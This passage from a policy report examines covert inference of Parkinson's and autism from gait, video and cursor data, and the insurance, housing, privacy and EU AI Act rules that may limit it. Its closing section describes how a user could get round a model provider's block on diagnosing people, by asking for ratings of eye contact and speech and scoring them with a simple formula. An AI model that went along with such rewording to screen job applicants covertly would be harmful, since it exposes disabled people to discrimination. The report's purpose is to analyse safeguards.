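But adverse selection is a poor argument for covert screening, because the spiral starts only if buyers know more than the insurer. If nobody has told the 100 people about their early signs, they have no special reason to buy, and the price can stay at $8,500. An insurer that secretly screened them would know more than they do.

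This argument is stronger once people can get the prediction themselves, for example from a watch. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that a genetic test can predict, is a possible precedent. Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2010 that Americans with the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. Predictions from movement are much less certain, so they would probably have less effect on who buys insurance.

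Even if the arithmetic is right, another objection to separate prices is that they would leave the 100 people who most need cover with a $40,000 bill, which few could pay, for a disease they did nothing to cause. Health insurance avoids this partly through subsidies and limited sign-up periods, but buyers of long-term care insurance get much less help.

Competition could lead insurers to screen even without adverse selection. If one company identified low-risk people and offered them coverage for $5,000, its competitors would be left with the customers who cost more to insure. A single company would find it hard to keep a promise not to screen, so a ban would work better if it covered the whole market.

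### What insurers collect, and what Colorado requires

Some insurers already collect movement data openly from willing customers. Since 2015, the American life insurer John Hancock has rewarded customers who share fitness-tracker data, and many car insurers record how customers brake and accelerate. These programmes do not show that any insurer has searched the data for signs of Parkinson's or autism. A life insurer might not bother, because it could reward high step counts without knowing why some customers walk less.

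A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of outside data and algorithms that unfairly discriminate against protected groups, including disabled people. The Casualty Actuarial Society lists credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics (such as recordings of driving) as examples of outside data. Insurers must document the principles by which they design, use and monitor their models, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). Since July 2026, car and health insurers have had to be ready to show that they comply.

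These rules leave large gaps for Parkinson's. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers life, car and health insurers, but not disability or long-term care insurers. The 2021 law treats a worse outcome for disabled people as unfair only if it exceeds what the expected costs justify. A model that accurately predicted expensive claims could therefore be lawful.

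Checks on how insurers' models affect disabled people may also be weak. The original rule for life insurers was meant to prevent racial discrimination, according to JD Supra (2023). Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (September 2025) still advised companies to watch for guidance on how to test their models.

New York's insurance regulator issued broader guidance in 2024. The regulator expects insurers to tell people whether they used AI or data from outside suppliers to set a price or decide on cover, and to let them ask which data led to the result. That would help someone who suspected an insurer had analysed their movements.

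### Britain's test of reasonableness

Britain's Equality Act lets an insurer treat a disabled person differently if the information it uses is relevant to the risk and comes from a source it can reasonably rely on, and if the treatment is reasonable. An insurer would struggle to show that today's movement models are a reliable source, because they are largely untested on new populations. Better models would weaken this protection, and it may not cover a healthy person whom an insurer expects to develop Parkinson's.

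British insurers have also agreed with the government not to require or pressure anyone to take a predictive genetic test. They may consider an existing result only for Huntington's disease, and only for life insurance above £500,000. Like the American laws, this agreement does not mention gait.

### What the Fair Housing Act forbids

The Fair Housing Act bans disability discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. A landlord who turned someone away because software had labelled them autistic would be breaking it, unless an exemption applied. The main exemptions cover some small landlords, such as an owner who lives in a building with no more than four homes.

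Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulations also ban landlords from asking whether an applicant has a disability, or about its nature or severity. Landlords may ask every applicant whether they can pay the rent and meet the other terms of the lease. They may also check whether someone qualifies for housing reserved for disabled people.

HUD wrote this ban in 1989 with ordinary questions in mind. As with employers, it is untested whether analysing a recording counts as asking.

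The Fair Housing Act protects people whom a landlord wrongly believes to be disabled, but only if the supposed impairment would substantially limit a major activity such as walking. Employment law has no such requirement. The Act would probably protect someone wrongly labelled as having Parkinson's, but it might not protect someone labelled as likely to develop it in seven years.

A neutral rule can also violate the Act if it has unequal effects (disparate impact), as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. Suppose a landlord accepts only applicants who finish an online form within five minutes, and this excludes many people with Parkinson's. Courts have used a three-step test:

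1. The applicant shows that the rule causes, or predictably will cause, a disproportionate harm.
2. The landlord shows that the rule is necessary for a legitimate purpose.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful rule would serve that purpose, such as a longer time limit.

### What tenant-screening companies look at

The best-documented screening products use financial and criminal records, not movement or video. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described one of them, CrimSAFE, in detail in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). CrimSAFE searches a database of criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions. The landlord chooses which offences count, how serious they must be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. The software then produces a "lease decision" from those criteria and the applicant's credit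 score.

*Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes screening based on credit scores, past evictions and criminal history. These descriptions don't rule out a lesser-known product that analyses video, but landlords have little obvious need for one, since they mainly want to know whether someone will pay the rent and look after the property.

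For now, disabled applicants probably face more danger from ordinary records than from these detection methods. Illness can leave people with debts that lower their credit scores, and a landlord who rejects everyone with a low score will exclude some of these people without knowing anything about their health.

### Challenging a score that nobody can see

The case against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, shows how hard it can be to challenge such a score. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 and received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

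Louis and others sued SafeRent in 2022, arguing that its score had unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the applicants' lawyers, Cohen Milstein, the formula counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored vouchers, which pay more than 73% of a holder's rent on average. Median credit scores were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

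SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million without admitting fault, and a judge approved the settlement in November 2024. The company agreed not to score applicants who use housing vouchers, and to have any new score it plans to use validated by an outside organisation acceptable to the applicants' side. For five years, landlords must certify that an applicant has no voucher before getting a score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The court will supervise the agreement for five years after SafeRent confirms the changes, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024).

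The case concerned race and income, not disability, and it settled without a court deciding whether the score was unlawful. It shows that applicants can challenge a formula they have never seen. But Louis knew that a company had scored her, her lawyers knew that the score left out something important, and public statistics suggested which groups it would disadvantage. A person rejected because of a hidden Parkinson's inference would probably have none of this information.

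The CrimSAFE case had the opposite outcome. It involved the same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. A landlord refused to let Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail, who had a serious brain injury, move in with her. She learned after about eight months that the reason was a pending shoplifting charge, which was later withdrawn. The landlord said it did not know the facts behind the report because it trusted CoreLogic.

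In February 2026 the appeals court ruled that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because the landlord had set the criteria and made the decision. But in the SafeRent case, the applicants alleged that landlords could not adjust the score and relied on it alone. A company that sold landlords a disability detector might therefore escape an unequal-effects claim by letting them choose the threshold, though the landlord would still be responsible for its decision.

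The court also dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim, ruling that an organisation cannot sue just because it spent money opposing a practice. This makes hidden screening harder to challenge, since such groups can notice a pattern more easily than a single applicant can.

Federal credit-reporting law requires landlords and insurers to tell people when a report from an outside company contributed to a refusal or a higher price, and it lets people ask that company for their file. But a landlord who analyzed their own recordings might not have to tell anyone.

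### The federal retreat on unequal effects

In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its regulations on unequal effects, including the three-step test. It cited President Trump's 2025 order against liability for unequal effects and a Supreme Court ruling that courts need not defer to agencies' interpretations of the law. HUD had not published a final rule by early December.

Rules with unequal effects could still be unlawful under the proposal. HUD says it "does not change any requirements or affect any rights", and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still stands. But courts would have to settle the test for when such rules are unlawful themselves, so the outcome could depend more on where an applicant lives. The ban on deliberately refusing disabled tenants and the separate regulation against asking about disability would not change.

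Federal enforcement has already weakened. HUD has said it will prioritize intentional discrimination (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). That approach is poorly suited to opaque scores, whose users may not know why the software rejects someone. But in September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026).

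Disability is the most common subject of American housing complaints. Local fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, more than 55% of them about disability, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*. These totals exclude complaints made to HUD, which refused to share its figures. They also do not show how many complaints were justified, and they would miss tenants who never learned that software had assessed them.

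## What safeguards could limit misuse and keep the medical benefit?

Anti-discrimination laws mostly apply when someone acts on what they know about a person's disability, which is hard to prove if they secretly used software to infer it. Privacy laws can apply earlier, when a company collects a recording or infers a disability from it. Engineers can also make disabilities harder to infer by keeping less data.

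### Why American medical privacy rules rarely apply

The main US medical privacy rules, issued under a 1996 law called HIPAA, cover health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle data for them. Coverage depends on who holds the information, so the rules protect a neurologist's note about a tremor but not a search engine's record of the same tremor in someone's cursor movements. They also don't cover employers, and they exempt the employment records a hospital keeps on its own staff.

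Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, fills part of this gap. It covers health information that a company infers from other data with an algorithm, and it treats inferring that information as collecting it. A website would need a Washington resident's consent to analyze their cursor movements for signs of Parkinson's, unless the analysis was necessary for a service they had requested. People can sue companies that break the law.

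But the Act does not protect people acting in an employment context, which probably includes job applicants. It also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law or the state's insurance privacy rules. It therefore protects people least from employers, banks and insurers, which have some of the strongest motives for screening them. California's general privacy law covers employees and applicants, but only at larger businesses, and it mostly lets people limit the use of their health data instead of requiring businesses to get consent first.

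### Inferred health data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from using data about someone's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An inference about someone's health very probably counts as health data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, has said inferences about sensitive characteristics can themselves be sensitive data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The EU's highest court took a similar view in a 2023 case against Meta.

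The court added that it makes no difference whether the information is correct. An employer therefore could not defend a secret Parkinson's flag by arguing that it was probably wrong, even though most people flagged when screening the general population don't have the condition.

The protection for health data applies most clearly once someone analyses a recording for signs of a condition. It is less clear whether an ordinary recording counts as health data before then. If every video of someone walking counted, shops would need a special justification for every security camera.

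Even explicit consent may not be enough at work, because regulators doubt that employees and applicants can consent freely when they might lose the job by refusing.

People can also ask an organisation what data it holds about them, which is one of the few ways to discover covert screening. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights.

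Those changes are not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, but they must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

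According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the AI Act bans software that uses biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The list does not include health or disability, so this ban does not stop a system that guesses from someone's walk that they have Parkinson's.

A separate ban does mention disability. As EPR, a European network of disability services, explains, it prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. A detector that only labels people would not break this ban. In 2021, two EU data-protection bodies asked for a much broader ban on automated recognition of faces, gait and other human features in public places, but legislators did not go that far.

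The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* notes that detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue falls outside this ban. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say the same about detecting that someone is ill, so the ban probably wouldn't cover a Parkinson's detector.

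The emotion ban may also help protect autistic applicants from software that judges enthusiasm from a person's face or voice, which could easily penalise someone who makes little eye contact. The Commission's 2025 guidance applies the ban to recruitment, so employers are not allowed to use such software on applicants.

### High-risk systems and the dates that apply

Software that uses biometric data to infer someone's health is "high-risk" under the AI Act, which means it is legal but regulated. Its makers must manage risks, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. An example in the European Commission's draft almost exactly matches the methods described here. It is a system that records patients' gait, infers early symptoms of disease and sorts patients by stage. The draft treats gait, keystrokes and click patterns as biometric data even if nobody uses them to identify anyone.

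A company could not avoid these rules by calling its detector a preliminary step before a human decision, because the exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover profiling, which includes evaluating a person's health. The draft guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. With the dates that it left unchanged, the timetable is:

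| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on the listed biometric inferences and on emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that a biometric categorisation or emotion recognition system is being used on them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for biometrics, hiring, and life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

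The duty to tell people matters most for covert screening, because it already applies, whichever trait the software infers. The high-risk rules have a large gap, because they won't cover systems already on the market when they take effect unless the design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using a 2027 interview tool for years. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

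The same regulation widened permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias where strictly necessary. Without any such permission, a company could not check whether its hiring software penalises disabled people, because it would not be allowed to know who was disabled.

### Hiding a person's identity does not hide the condition

Clinics need video that shows the signs of a condition without revealing the patient's identity to everyone who handles it. A technique that hides identity but keeps those signs may do nothing to stop a bank from screening its customers for disease, because the bank needs to know who they are but has no need for the signs.

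In *Crowdsourced privacy-preserved feature tagging of short home videos* (Washington, Tariq and colleagues, 2021), online workers rated home videos of children with their faces hidden and voices altered. One model based on these ratings still recognised 96% of the autistic children and correctly classified 80% of the others as not autistic.

Washington, Chrisman and colleagues (2022), in *Crowd annotations can approximate clinical autism impressions from short home videos*, then altered the whole picture. They used videos of 30 autistic and 30 neurotypical children, matched for age and sex, and recruited the 40 best raters from a pool of 1,000. Each rater saw only one version of each video:

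1. The original.
2. A pixelated version, which the researchers made by shrinking each frame to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it again.
3. An "optical flow" version, which replaced the picture with colours showing the direction and speed of movement.
4. A heavily blurred version.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Pixelated | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
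| Optical flow | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Blurred | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The model classified 54 of the 60 children correctly from the original videos and 50 from the blurred ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is encouraging for clinics, because families could get a useful screening result without showing strangers a clear picture of their child or home. But it also means an employer could blur every interview video and still look for autism.

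Much of the evidence was probably in the sound, which these changes did not alter. Four of the nine behaviours the model used concerned speech or language. In a smaller test on other videos, accuracy was 93% with both the weakest blur and a blur as wide as the whole picture. Removing the sound might hide autism better, as it did when Gemini rated videos, but a clinic would lose the same information.

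Replacing a video with measurements has a similar limit. A clinic that stores only the speed and width of finger taps removes the patient's face but keeps the data a model needs to detect Parkinson's.

Removing names does not make such data anonymous either. In Cavallo and colleagues' study, a model could tell which of 40 children had made each reaching movement. Trewin and colleagues note that disabled people are often the easiest to identify in supposedly anonymous data, for example when only one person in a neighbourhood uses a wheelchair. Changing someone's gait in a video enough to prevent recognition could also remove signs of disease, because stride length and arm swing can reveal both who a person is and whether they are ill.

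### Keeping less cursor and keyboard data

Website operators who want to know which buttons people use can store the clicks and discard the pointer's path. If they need the path, they can save the pointer's position less often. Two readings a second are too few to capture a tremor's rhythm, but they would still reveal slow movement.

Adding random errors to recorded times protects occasional visitors better than regular ones. Suppose Parkinson's makes a person hold the mouse button for 50 milliseconds longer, and the website adds a new random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds to each recorded time. The error hides the difference in a single click. Over 400 clicks, though, the standard deviation of the average error is only 100/√400, or 5 milliseconds, so the difference is easy to see. A company that adds random errors therefore also needs to delete old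 data or stop linking visits by the same person.

This safeguard is harder to apply to fraud detection, which depends on precise timing. A bank could instead keep only a recent profile of each customer, which would make gradual slowing over several years harder to detect.

### Screening on the user's own device

Eric Horvitz, who worked on the Microsoft studies of Bing users, has suggested an optional detector that would run entirely on a person's own phone or computer (*Your Computer May Know You Have Parkinson’s. Shall It Tell You?*, Stanford Magazine, 2018). It could prepare notes for a doctor's visit or, in another version, alert the doctor directly.

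Running the detector on the user's device would keep months of searches and movements off a company's servers while preserving the medical benefit. But this protects people only if they control the device. On a work laptop, an employer might be able to read the result. Distributing a working detector to millions of people would also make it available to anyone who wanted to use it on someone else's data.

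### Consent, data access and licences

Agreeing to a website's terms is poor evidence that someone agreed to a health test. According to Stanford Magazine, Bing told users in its terms that their anonymised records might be used in research, but few people would expect this to include screening for Parkinson's. *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* calls consent to secondary uses of social media data "largely infeasible". This is a reason to avoid secondary uses that could harm people, or to ask for separate consent at the time.

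Trewin and colleagues describe a proposed international standard that would let people state which data they will share, with whom, for what purpose and for how long. A service would have to declare which data it needed. Someone could then allow a website to use cursor movements for fraud detection but not for health research. Checking whether the company had complied would still require an audit.

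Access controls offer some protection for data collected in research. Anyone can download the PhysioNet gait recordings, which makes results easier to check but also lets a company train a detector on them. UK Biobank requires researchers to apply and describe a health-related project. How much this protects participants depends on what UK Biobank accepts as health research. The *Observer* reported in 2023 that UK Biobank had shared de-identified data with companies working in insurance. UK Biobank replied that it shares data only for health research in the public interest.

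Some developers also publish models under licences that forbid discrimination or other listed uses. A licence can deter an established company and give the developer grounds to sue, but someone who breaks it in secret is unlikely to be caught. A licence that bans all non-medical use could stop a regulator or campaign group from testing whether hiring software penalises people for signs of Parkinson's or autism.

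Trewin and colleagues propose that any system that detects disability-related traits should make its inferences visible to the person, optional, and open to challenge. These safeguards would suit their example of a stutter detector that improves speech recognition, because the user could see when it was active, turn it off, or correct it.

This safeguard would work less well in hiring. An applicant who declines the analysis may look as if they have something to hide, so the right to decline helps little unless the employer never learns who used it. To challenge a false Parkinson's flag, the applicant might have to see a neurologist and hand over medical records, the kind of disclosure the safeguard was meant to prevent. A better rule is for employers not to make the inference at all. Showing people the inference also creates a problem in medical uses, because some do not want to know the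 result.

### Should a company tell someone it has detected a likely disease?

The first argument for telling people their results is that they have a right to information about themselves. Participants in *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease*, a study with a patient panel, stressed a right to know about any analysis of their health data. If a company keeps a result secret, it can use information that the person cannot check or act on.

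Detection may also have a medical benefit. *Identification of Prodromal Parkinson Disease* (Rees, Noyce and Schrag, 2024) cites evidence that lifestyle changes may affect the onset and progression of Parkinson's.

However, no drug can yet slow the disease in its earliest stages, and the news could change how someone sees the rest of their life. Rees and colleagues say catastrophic reactions appear to be rare, but most of the direct evidence comes from people at risk of single-gene conditions. People who get an unexpected message from a search engine may react differently. They might also have to disclose the warning, or the tests that followed, when applying for life insurance.

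False alarms greatly weaken the case for telling people they were flagged. If Youngmann and colleagues' estimate that 25% of the 17,843 Bing users they flagged had Parkinson's is right, contacting all of them would have given about 13,400 people a false warning. Horvitz had the same worry about using searches to detect cancer, and asked whether researchers knew enough to avoid sending tens of thousands of people to their doctors unnecessarily.

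*The prodromal individuals’ perspective on active recruitment for early detection of α-synucleinopathies* surveyed people with a sleep disorder in which they act out their dreams, which often precedes Parkinson's or a related disease. Almost all thought it ethical to tell people about their risk if this respected their autonomy. However, they had joined a study, and their risk was far higher than that of someone flagged for moving a mouse slowly. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that people would welcome a warning that is usually wrong.

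Respecting a wish not to know is also difficult. According to a response discussed in the patient-panel study, people must understand a risk before they can agree not to hear about it. If a company flags someone and then asks, "Do you want to know whether you may have Parkinson's?", it has already revealed much of the answer.

The best solution is to describe the condition and the likely number of false alarms to everyone before any analysis, ask whether they want a result, and analyse only the data of those who do. *The future digital outpatient clinic for movement disorders*, a position paper, argues that predictions should also come with counselling and psychological support. A company that cannot arrange this should not run the test. If it has already flagged people without asking them, it should generally delete unreliable results instead of sending warnings, but it should answer honestly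 if someone asks what it holds about them.

A more accurate test, or a treatment that worked better when started early, would change the balance. The balance is also different for a young autistic child, who may benefit from support now, although a parent would make the choice for the child.

### What fails when anyone can use a general-purpose model

A recruiter who uploads a video interview to a language model to look for signs of Parkinson's or autism needs no training data, specialist software or engineers. Limiting access to medical datasets or putting a licence on a purpose-built detector would not stop this. On-device processing protects only the data that stays on the device, and the employer already has the interview video.

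The company that provides a language model can block requests to diagnose people in videos. But it often can't tell a recruiter from a parent seeking help for a child, so a strict rule would remove some of the medical benefit. A user could avoid the word "autism", ask the model to rate eye contact, facial expressions and speech, and enter the ratings into a simple formula such as LR5, which needs only five. People can also run models with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no provider sees the request.

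The GDPR applies to an employer whichever tool it uses. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the developer's duties. But a single upload to such a system leaves much less evidence than a contract for a detector, and the GDPR generally does not cover someone who privately checks a video of a neighbour or a date.

Deleting recordings, or never making them, still works because it leaves nothing to upload. An employer could interview a candidate live without recording it, or keep written notes and delete the video after making a decision. This can conflict with the need for evidence and with rules such as California's requirement to keep hiring data for four years. Where employers must keep a video, an outside custodian could hold it and release it only for a complaint or an audit, so that recruiters could not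 later search it for signs of disability.
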